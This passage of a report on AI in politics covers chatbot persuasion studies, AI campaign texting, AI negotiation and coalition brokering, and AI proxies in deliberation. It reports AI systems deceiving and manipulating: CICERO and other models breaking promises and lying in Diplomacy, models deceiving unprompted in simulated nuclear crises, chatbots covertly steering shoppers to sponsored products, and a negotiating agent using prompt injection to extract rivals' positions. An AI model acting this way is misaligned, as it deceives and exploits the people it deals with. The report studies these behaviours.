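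The experiment doesn't show how long either effect lasts, because the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey when the first effect turned out to be so small. They changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not use post-training to make it more persuasive. They also studied one subject for eight weeks, while a company could favour one party across hundreds of subjects for years. But persuasion was probably easier than it would normally be, because few people had firm views on basic income and the researchers paid users to have at least ten conversations a week.

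### Texting a million voters

A campaign that texts voters can be open about its purpose, but it still needs them to reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and, in some campaigns, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it anyway. He said this was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

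Few voters reply to AI campaign messages. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded (CBS, cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). In Wisconsin's 2026 state supreme court race, the group Defend Our Courts used a virtual assistant to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%.

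Vendors give higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that 5–10% of people respond. But his company's own totals come to about one conversation per hundred texts. Both figures could be correct if the company texted each person several times or doesn't count one-word replies as conversations.

Reply rates put a limit on what even a very persuasive bot can achieve. Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1.7% of them reply. If each of those 17,000 people moves 10 points towards the candidate on a 0 to 100 scale, the average shift among everyone texted is

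$$0.017 \times 10 = 0.17 \text{ points.}$$

This assumes that the text has no effect on people who ignore it, including the ones it annoys. It also assumes that people who reply are as persuadable as paid participants, and that their conversations are long enough to persuade them. But Santalucia says only 10–20% of people who reply exchange ten or more texts. The last column below assumes that 15% do, and that nobody else changes their mind.

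| Reply rate | Replies per million people | Average shift if everyone who replies moves 10 points | Average shift if only 15% of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 9,000 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.7% (campaign cited by Tadepalli) | 17,000 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 5% (vendor's low figure) | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 10% (vendor's high figure) | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

If 10% of the 17,000 switched from the opponent to the candidate, those 1,700 people would change the margin by 3,400 votes. A gain of this size could decide a very close race but few others, and only if the change lasted until people voted. The real number is probably lower, because some of those who reply already support the candidate and others reply only to complain.

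The alternatives to AI aren't very powerful either. Ordinary political texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, quotes an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving roughly a quarter to a half per persuaded voter would be a good reason to use AI, but it is much less than the near-zero price of generating text might suggest, because most of the money goes to getting people's attention, and AI does little to reduce that cost.

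AI could even make voters' attention harder to get. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, says that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. She doubts that AI should "rescue channels that people already hate". If bots make it cheaper to follow up on each reply, campaigns have reason to send more texts, which would give voters more reason to ignore them.

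Campaigns may still benefit from conversations that persuade nobody. Santalucia presents his product partly as a way of listening to voters, and a candidate would learn something from 17,000 replies about rents or hospital closures that might not show up in a poll of 800 people. But the replies come only from people willing to text a campaign, so a candidate who treated them as representative could easily misjudge the electorate.

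### Advertisements and the missing swing

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion works as well in the world as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Any campaign or intelligence agency can buy systems that out-argue champion debaters. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and did badly. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

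He finds the same absence online. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, so none had attracted much of a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This is reasonable evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Elections swing for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Polls can miss because of who answers them or who turns out to vote. Even if every text conversation had worked as well as one in a laboratory, the reach calculation gives a shift of only 0.17 points. That would be invisible beside a four-point polling error, so we would expect to see no clear effect, as Tadepalli observes.

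The advertising figures are also a poor test of the laboratory findings, which came from conversations with chatbots. Those chatbots did better than advertisements, but that gives no reason to expect an AI-generated advertisement to beat an ordinary one. It may do worse if viewers know the campaign used AI to make it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research in which the foundation of the political consultants' trade association added AI disclaimers to both real and fake videos. Voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried a disclaimer.

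Much like Velez and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes the gap to attention, which people in a study volunteer but a canvasser has to win at the door. This explanation is about access to listeners, so it is compatible with the claim that AI argues better than people do. A campaign could test both claims by randomly choosing which voters its bot texts and comparing them with voters it didn't text. It would have to count everyone it tried to reach, including those who never replied.

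*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a broader assessment from the research organisation Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. This seems to conflict with the debater experiments because Linch uses "persuasion" for a much wider set of abilities, including building relationships, seizing attention, shaping what large groups believe, and deceiving people. The professionals in the comparison include diplomats, salespeople and authors as well as canvassers.

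Linch acknowledges that the experiments support a higher ranking, and that they may understate what the models can do because ethics rules bar researchers from using the most ruthless methods. A covert experiment on Reddit, in which AI accounts invented personal histories, supports this. But AI persuasion seems to have had far less reach and effect in the world than professional-level ability would suggest. Linch gives this impression more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

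That is a sensible way to estimate AI's total influence, but it is less useful for deciding which jobs to give it. If a model is excellent at written argument and poor at building relationships, an average of the two describes neither ability. A campaign writing to voters who have already asked for information doesn't need a bot that can get their attention. A party whip has to win over the same colleagues month after month, so relationships may be most of the job.

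### Suspicion of bias, and a voice on the telephone

Voters who listen to a speaker may still not be persuaded if they distrust the speaker. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people believe it favours the other party. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, had three rounds of conversation to try to change each participant's mind.

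Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources. The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%.

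People who saw the strongest warning wrote more than the others and argued back more, so the warning probably put them on the defensive rather than leading them to ignore the chatbot. The warning worked on both Democrats and Republicans, with no clear difference between them.

Warnings therefore give rival politicians an easy but partial defence against each other's bots, since more than 70% of the effect survived. It is uncertain how far this result applies to campaign bots, because participants were talking to a general assistant that many of them had considered neutral, and it was defending the view of most economists. People would probably not expect neutrality from a bot that introduces itself as a candidate's assistant. They may trust it less at first, but a warning may also reduce its influence less.

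Using AI may also harm the campaign's reputation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people to imagine hearing from either a human campaigner or a chatbot that was trying to change their opinion on an issue they had named. The paper describes both a penalty for persuasion and a penalty for AI in the United States and Britain. Imagined contact is weak evidence of how people would react to a real text, but the calculation of reach leaves out this possible harm.

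Speech might help AI reach people who ignore texts. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a team led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University had AI agents argue with about 4,300 American adults in live telephone calls in May and June 2025. Half the participants discussed national defence spending and the rest discussed aid to the poor. The researchers randomly gave each agent a male- or female-sounding voice and kept the instructions the same, which would be almost impossible with human callers.

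The voice made no meaningful difference to persuasiveness overall. On average, female participants were easier to persuade than male participants, and opinions moved more on defence than on aid. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports that female-sounding voices were penalised when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. A campaign that gives its bot a voice could therefore face prejudices that it would avoid with text.

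The study extends the evidence on AI persuasion from text to live speech. But it compared AI voices with each other, so it can't show whether an AI caller is better than a skilled human one. The participants were also survey panelists who had signed up to take part, while voters may not answer a campaign's call. Campaigns have largely moved to texting because phone banks declined along with landlines, as Josh Justice of the texting company Peerly told NPR.

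### Voters who ask

A voter who asks a chatbot for a recommendation probably pays more attention to the answer than to a text from a stranger. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). No campaign had hired these chatbots, but McQue reports that they got facts about voting wrong before the midterms and recommended candidates.

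People seem to rarely ask AI for voting recommendations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% were about politics, public policy and social issues in general, and about 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. On Velez and colleagues' own service, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

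A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. In the field experiment, basic income came up in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, but it came up at least once for 60% of the group because each person had dozens of conversations. Election questions are probably more concentrated among people who follow politics closely, and Velez and colleagues note that such people are usually the hardest to persuade. The September figures also date from more than a month before polling day, when many voters had not yet looked at their ballots.

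Shopping experiments hint at how much chatbots could covertly influence people who ask them for help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which reports experiments with 2,012 participants, chatbots built on five leading models steered shoppers towards sponsored products. The steering was highly effective, and most shoppers did not notice it. Unlike the users in the basic income experiment, these shoppers came to the chatbot with a decision to make. People have weaker loyalties to products than to parties, so the same methods would probably work less well in a presidential race, though choosing between two unfamiliar candidates for a county office is more like shopping.

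Campaigns could also influence a chatbot's answers without owning it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to publish clearer material on specific issues, starting from a problem as a voter would. The study also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice can reach voters through a chatbot they chose to consult, without sending them anything. Velez and colleagues did not test this kind of influence, but they suggest that a chatbot drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect than their hidden instruction did.

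Some voters will have little to check a chatbot's answer against. In November 2026, Californians had to decide fourteen statewide propositions and vote for governor and Congress. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure proposition may have heard nothing from either side, and may base their vote on that one answer.

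## Can AI systems negotiate and build coalitions?

Unlike a canvasser, who can persuade voters one at a time, a coalition broker has to keep several parties in agreement at once, and any of them may get a better offer from somebody else. The broker has to find trades that benefit every partner and make promises they believe. Its partners also have to trust it in later negotiations, because a party that feels cheated over housing is unlikely to help with the budget.

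After Israel's election on 27 October 2026, Gadi Eisenkot had until 6 December to form a government. The Straits Times' *Israel’s Eisenkot clinches first coalition agreement in bid to form government* (2026) reports that he reached his first coalition agreement with Avigdor Lieberman's party, Israel Our Home. But another party, the Democrats, paused its talks with him while he explored a unity government, so a broker can lose one possible partner just by talking to another.

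Language models can find trades and close deals in structured negotiations, and stronger models tend to get better terms than weaker ones. Models are much less reliable at keeping promises. Nearly all the evidence comes from games and simulations, and there is no known case of an AI brokering a real political coalition.

### A trade that costs the council

Take the council of nine again, now with two different schemes to consider. A proposal still needs five votes.

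| Group | Seats | Housing scheme | Bus scheme | Both schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| B | 3 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Whole council | 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the council voted on each scheme separately, the housing would lose by three votes to six because only B wants it, and the buses would lose by two to seven because only C wants them. But if C votes for the housing and B votes for the buses in return, both schemes pass by five votes to four. B and C then gain three points each and A loses eight, so the council as a whole loses two, assuming that a point is worth the same to every group.

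A skilled broker can therefore leave the group as a whole worse off. In the council's earlier dispute, the trade between A and C raised the total by two points, while this one lowers it by two. Both deals look alike to the partners, who gain each time while the third group loses. A broker that works for one partner has no reason to count the third group's loss.

The new trade is also unstable, because at each step a different majority prefers something else.

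| Current plan | Counter-offer | Who prefers it | Change in their points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither scheme | Pass both | B and C (5 votes) | B from 0 to +3, C from 0 to +3 |
| Both schemes | Pass the housing only | A and B (7 votes) | A from −8 to −4, B from +3 to +5 |
| Housing only | Pass neither | A and C (6 votes) | A from −4 to 0, C from −2 to 0 |

The last offer brings the council back to where it started, and B and C can make their trade again. Passing only the buses doesn't help, because A and B would rather have neither scheme. The result therefore depends on when the offers stop. If the vote comes straight after B and C trade, A loses eight points. If A has time to make B an offer, A loses only four, and if A then has time to approach C, it loses nothing. An AI broker that can write and send an offer in seconds has an advantage over a group that must call a meeting first, especially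 just before a deadline.

Looking further ahead also helps. B gains two points by accepting A's offer, but if A then joins C to defeat the housing, B ends up with zero instead of three. A broker that foresaw this would keep B in its deal with C. C would still have to trust B to foresee it too, or find a way to hold B to the deal.

### Finding a deal

Much of the research on AI negotiation involves two agents making a business deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

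In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate. Each pair had several issues to settle, so both sides could gain by logrolling, as in the council, but neither could leave for a better offer from a third party.

Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents reached deals more often, which earned them more points overall in the scenarios with several issues, but they got less from the deals they reached than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more for themselves from each deal but created less value in total. Some of this pattern may come from which talks succeeded. If a warm agent rescues talks that a colder one would have abandoned, its average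 deal will look worse.

The best style for a political party probably depends on what happens if the talks fail. A small party that would otherwise spend four years in opposition has good reason to prefer a warm broker, while a party that nobody can govern without can risk pushing harder.

The best all-round agent had instructions to prepare at length before negotiating. It worked out its priorities, an acceptable range, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value created, the 93rd for value claimed for itself and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. Human negotiators know they should prepare like this but often lack the time, so preparation is a promising job for AI even if a person does the talking.

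The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means putting commands into a message so that the model reading it obeys them. It made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them to improve any offer that was worse than what they had revealed. It ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction. That may not matter in a one-time sale, but it would matter to a party whip, who needs the same legislators' cooperation on later votes.

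Prompt injection also puts the attacked party at risk. A broker needs to know its principal's reservation point, the worst deal the principal would accept. If another party's agent can extract it, the principal will probably end up with a deal close to that point. The best all-round agent had safeguards to keep its strategy private, and a political broker would need them too.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations against the agents. People's satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.54 with those from AI counterparts, so warmth probably helps with people as well. The competition did not include negotiations between two people, so it can't show whether the agents were better than skilled human negotiators.

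### When one side has a better agent

A large party may be able to afford a better model than a small one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests how much a difference in model capability matters when a buyer and a seller bargain in a supply chain. GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, a less capable model from the same company. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini earned $680 as the seller. The $251 gap arose because GPT-5.2 was both the better seller and the tougher buyer.

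The leading models from different companies also bargained differently. Gemini 3 Pro earned $843 when it sold to GPT-5.2, which earned $711 when it sold to Gemini. Qwen3-Max earned only $315 when it sold to Gemini, which earned $587 against it. Some models seem to agree to terms that favor the buyer, whether they are buying or selling. A party that chose a broker for its general ability could therefore end up with one that concedes too easily.

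*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found what looks like a much smaller effect in consumer sales. Buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than when both sides used the strong model, DeepSeek-R1. But a small price increase can raise profit substantially. If a product costs $90 to make and sells for $100, a 2% higher price raises profit by 20%. The comparison also covered only the 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal, so it leaves out losses from failed talks.

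In a council, the number of seats each side holds limits what a better agent can achieve. B needs C's two votes however badly C negotiates. But a weak negotiator might trade those votes for a smaller bus scheme than B would have accepted.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could use their agents to dominate everyone else. It discusses two remedies others have proposed: a basic level of service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Only the basic service would be much use in a legislature. C can't pass the bus scheme without B, so it has to deal with B whatever model B uses. A basic service could even narrow existing gaps, since large parties already have more advisers and researchers than small ones.

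### Promises in Diplomacy

Coalition partners often have only each other's word, whereas business negotiations usually end in a contract. The board game Diplomacy tests how players behave when they have to rely on promises. Seven players, each in charge of a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 wins. Before each move, they exchange private messages. They then reveal their orders at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their promises.

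In 2022, Meta introduced CICERO, which combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Meta had tried to train it to be honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) documents cases in which it made promises it never intended to keep, broke agreements and told outright lies, including one about having a girlfriend.

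CICERO seems to win more through good tactics than good diplomacy. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between people and CICERO, which won 20 of them. In another 180 games, copies of CICERO played each other using different methods of communication. The best method added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Meta had also built a strong player, Diplodocus, for a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

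The games with people show how CICERO compared with human players when both were writing to a human.

| Measure | Human sender | CICERO as sender |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that changed the recipient's move | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Messages with a commitment that the sender then broke | 1.5% | 0.76% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 7.1% | 14.4% |

People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, even though it seems to have broken its word less often than they did. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because about half of the cases the researchers' software flagged were false alarms. The software also looked only for promises about particular moves, so it would have missed a player who agreed to an alliance and then attacked. The examples in *AI Deception* show that CICERO sometimes deceived people, but not how often, so they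 are compatible with these figures.

People also lied to CICERO more often than to each other. They marked about 5% of their messages to it as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2% of their messages to each other (45 of roughly 2,280). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players believed CICERO would not hold a grudge. If politicians thought the same way, an AI broker would be told more lies than a human whip, and whoever it worked for would plan votes based on them.

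CICERO is now mainly of historical interest because general-purpose language models can play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score.

The researchers also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. GPT-4o identified the promises and judged whether each model's next orders kept them. Overall, the models broke from 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises, and the rate depended heavily on what they had promised.

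| Model | Promises to stay neutral that it broke | Promises of support that it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 72% |

A player who promises support agrees to use one of their own units to help another player's. This is the closest thing in the game to a vote trade, and the models broke between two-thirds and three-quarters of these promises. They more often kept promises to stay out of the way, which usually required them to give up less. The percentages are much higher than CICERO's partly because CICERO's are shares of all messages, not just of promises.

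Some of the broken promises may have been failed attempts to help rather than betrayals, because GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. A partner who needed the support would have lost it either way. Similarly, in a council, a broker that forgets how it promised to vote does as much immediate damage as one that lies.

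Instructions strongly affected how the models played. Devstral-Small won three games out of ten with simple instructions and nine out of ten when told to attack constantly. A principal who wants a trustworthy broker may therefore be able to get one partly by asking for it, though these experiments used instructions meant to win games and did not test instructions to keep promises.

Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale, but with messages its lead shrank to 0.65, too small to distinguish from zero. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Every, which launched a public AI Diplomacy project, described o3 as a schemer that manipulated other models and said that Claude often chose peace over victory. Only one player can win at Diplomacy, so a preference for peace is a handicap there. A coalition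 partner might value that preference in an AI broker, but the party that hired the broker might not.

More recent models still use deception when they compete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. The models signalled intentions they did not mean to follow, without being prompted to deceive. A nuclear crisis gives players unusually strong reasons to mislead each other, so deception could be much rarer in ordinary politics.

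Among human Diplomacy players, concrete proposals and good relationships seem to go together with success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) analysed messages from about 4,000 games. Players gained more territory in game years when they discussed specific moves (a correlation of 0.24), built rapport (0.20) or gave reasons (0.18). The correlations are modest, and players who are already doing well may simply have more people to talk to. When small language models wrote replies in the same situations, they differed most from people in how they offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts. Training on successful human messages made the models more like people, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it helped them win.

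Agents could also avoid the problem of trust by making binding promises. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Diplomacy agents agree on joint plans as binding contracts. Legislators can't usually sign an enforceable contract to vote a certain way, but they can put both halves of a trade into a single motion. This would stop B from taking C's votes for the housing and then opposing the buses, but A could still make B a better offer before the vote.

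### Simulated coalitions and parliaments

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) imitates coalition talks more closely than the game Diplomacy, which has no voters, manifestos or budgets. It simulates the negotiations that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The researchers trained a separate version of the Gemma 3 model on the manifesto of each of the three parties that went on to govern, N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld. The three agents negotiated over 22 policy areas. Another agent played the formateur, the politician who leads the talks, and wrote the final agreement after four rounds.

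The researchers ran the simulation three times and compared 2,629 items with the real coalition agreement. About 10% of the items matched fully, 36% matched in part and 54% were absent. The agents did best on education and worst on finance and the budget, where only 1% of items matched fully. This is a serious weakness because deals between parties often depend on money.

Many of the items absent from the real agreement were inventions. About 22% of all items first appeared during the negotiation, with no basis in any party's manifesto or opening position. One was a target of spending 1.15% of gross national product on education. The simulation also reversed some of what the parties had actually agreed. It strengthened Unia, Belgium's equality body, while the real agreement wound down the government's involvement with it.

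The partial and full matches add up to 46%, but they are weak evidence of negotiating skill. Van Mulders and colleagues chose the three parties in advance, so the agents never had to find a majority or defend one against rival offers. Many of the matching items came straight from the manifestos, and the researchers did not test how well copying manifesto promises would score. Gemma 3 was also released years after the real agreement, so its training data may have included the text. Another AI model graded the matches, and the researchers had not yet checked a sample of its grades against those of human experts.

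In early tests of the simulation, the researchers used a standard model as the formateur, and it favoured moderate parties even when given figures for each party's voting power. They replaced it with the version trained on the manifesto of N-VA, the largest party, and told it to act as a neutral broker. N-VA then had 40% of the measurable influence on the final agreement, though it held half of the coalition's seats. Earlier research that Van Mulders and colleagues review, based on 2,225 records from the European Parliament, found that untrained models leaned towards the positions of dominant parties. Because general-purpose models favoured moderate parties in one study and dominant parties in the other, a party can't assume that such a model will be neutral or predict which way it will lean.

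Other researchers simulate individual legislators. One system that Van Mulders and colleagues describe predicted members' votes with 91.8% accuracy. A whip could use such predictions to decide whom to approach. But most legislators vote with their party most of the time, so a system can be right about nearly everyone and still misjudge the few waverers who decide a close vote.

*PoliticalSim* (2026) adds lobbyists to a simulated legislature. With all four models tested, interest groups that stood to gain from a bill reported its benefit to a legislator's district accurately or exaggerated it. Groups that stood to lose reported it accurately or understated it. More than 60% of the simulated legislators cited local interests, industry or jobs when they explained their votes, while only 1–2% of explanations mentioned the national interest. Real politicians have good reasons to present local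 interests as national ones, so a simulation in which hardly anyone does this leaves out part of how legislatures work.

There is little research on how AI agents form coalitions with each other, according to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). In the paper's 2,400 trials with three kinds of model, agents formed significantly more stable coalitions when they used a five-step procedure to compare their options. Better reasoning of this kind could help B see why it should stay with C, but it can't remove the cycle, because every outcome open to the council loses to some other in a majority vote.

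### From simulations to real majorities

Companies already let AI agents negotiate contracts. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using an automated system in 2022 to renegotiate terms with suppliers because it had too many for its staff to deal with individually. There is no known equivalent in politics, where deals differ from supplier contracts, which set a price and a delivery date and can be enforced in court. Coalition partners may disagree about what they are trading, and they have to explain the result to their own members.

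Most of the simulations also leave out the prospect of needing the same partners for years, which, as Elster argued, helps the bargains in real coalitions hold. In Diplomacy, allies know that only one of them can win, so each expects the other to turn on them eventually. Some of the models that broke most of their promises of support might keep more of their promises in a long partnership. They might also keep small promises for years and break an important one just before an election.

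A party could test whether AI can find trades between real parties without giving it any authority. Before real talks began, the party could ask a model to list the trades that each possible partner would accept, then have its usual negotiators conduct the talks without seeing the list. Afterwards, it could compare the list with what the partners accepted. This would not test whether the partners would trust an AI to keep a deal.

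## What is the case for letting AI speak and bargain for people?

Political representation takes time and money that most people don't have. A property developer can pay a lobbyist to follow a housing bill for a year, while a tenant who works evenings may not get to any public meetings about it. Supporters of AI in political roles often start from this gap. They also argue that elected representatives learn little about what their constituents want, that a mediator with no career at stake could find agreements that rivals miss, and that human deliberation breaks down in large groups. Researchers have built systems that test parts of each argument, mostly in trials where the participants had nothing to lose.

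### An advocate for people who have none

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate public consultations, even those open to everyone. An AI agent could read every document and attend every meeting for someone who can't. AI can also help people speak for themselves. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) describes a study in which researchers added language models to mixed groups of Afghan men and women discussing contentious issues. The women then contributed a wider range of ideas.

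In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that represent people in a meeting. Each agent interviews a person about the topic, then joins a text discussion with other people's agents, sending one message per round. After each round, a separate AI called the Policy Writer revises a draft policy. In 1,000 early trials with simulated people, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety, so that more money for one meant less for the others.

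To measure each person's influence, they compared the group's final budget with the one that person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $i$, and $g_i$ is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 but the group chose 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80.

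In 5,947 simulated discussions, people got closer to their preferred budget if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more than those on any of the other four models.

This is a serious problem for the argument that AI would make representation more equal. If everyone had a free agent, the tenant would at least have a voice in the meeting. But people who knew how to instruct an agent, or had a better model, would still have more influence, as they would in bargaining. An organiser could limit message length and rotate the speaking order, but would find it harder to stop people from asking for a stubborn agent.

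The researchers then had 746 Americans try three ways of setting a budget.

| How the person took part | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Joined a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Gave an interview, then let an agent speak for them | 6.9 |
| Gave an interview to a single AI, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. They rated speaking through an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves. But one participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," and another complained of having "no agency in the discussion". How accurate participants found their agent explained almost none of their preference for speaking directly, so more accurate agents probably wouldn't eliminate that preference.

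Some participants struggled to keep up with the AI agents when speaking for themselves. An ordinary meeting might have suited them better, but the experiment didn't include one. Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, and opinion was evenly split. Participants with less cooperative agents viewed being represented more favourably. If that holds outside the experiment, people will want agents that gain influence at other people's expense.

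### What representatives don't hear

Elections give politicians little information about what voters want. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders observe in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025, excerpted from their book *Rewiring Democracy*) that campaigns centre on a few issues, and the winner works out the rest. Politicians also see polls and social media, and they meet some constituents, usually a few at a time. An AI that knew each constituent's views could give politicians much more detail.

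Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could fill in some of this detail. In an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers compared random pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The researchers trained six models on some of these choices and on details such as each volunteer's age, location and political orientation. The models then predicted choices left out of their training data.

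The models' predictions did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. But that rule is easy to beat, because few people agree with everything in a party's programme. Adding the predictions to a sample of volunteers also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone. A politician with such a system might discover that many left-wing constituents support one of the right's proposals.

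The main objection is that a prediction may reflect people in general more than the constituent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict individuals' scores on personality questionnaires, and found that many predictions stayed close to the population average. Such predictions can have a low average error while capturing almost nothing specific to any individual. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones but vary less within each party. A system that simulates constituents this way could hide the people a politician most needs to hear about, those whose views don't fit their party.

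### Delegates and trustees

Even a perfect account of what people want doesn't settle what their representative should do. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee view in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". James Madison also hoped that elected representatives would improve on public opinion, but he warned in the Federalist Papers that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." His warning gives voters a reason to prefer delegates, who do what the voters would do.

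The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that someone who only carries out instructions is a tool, and that someone who regularly ignores people's wishes isn't representing them. In her account, representatives act in the interests of the people they represent, remain responsive to them, and owe them a good explanation when going against their wishes.

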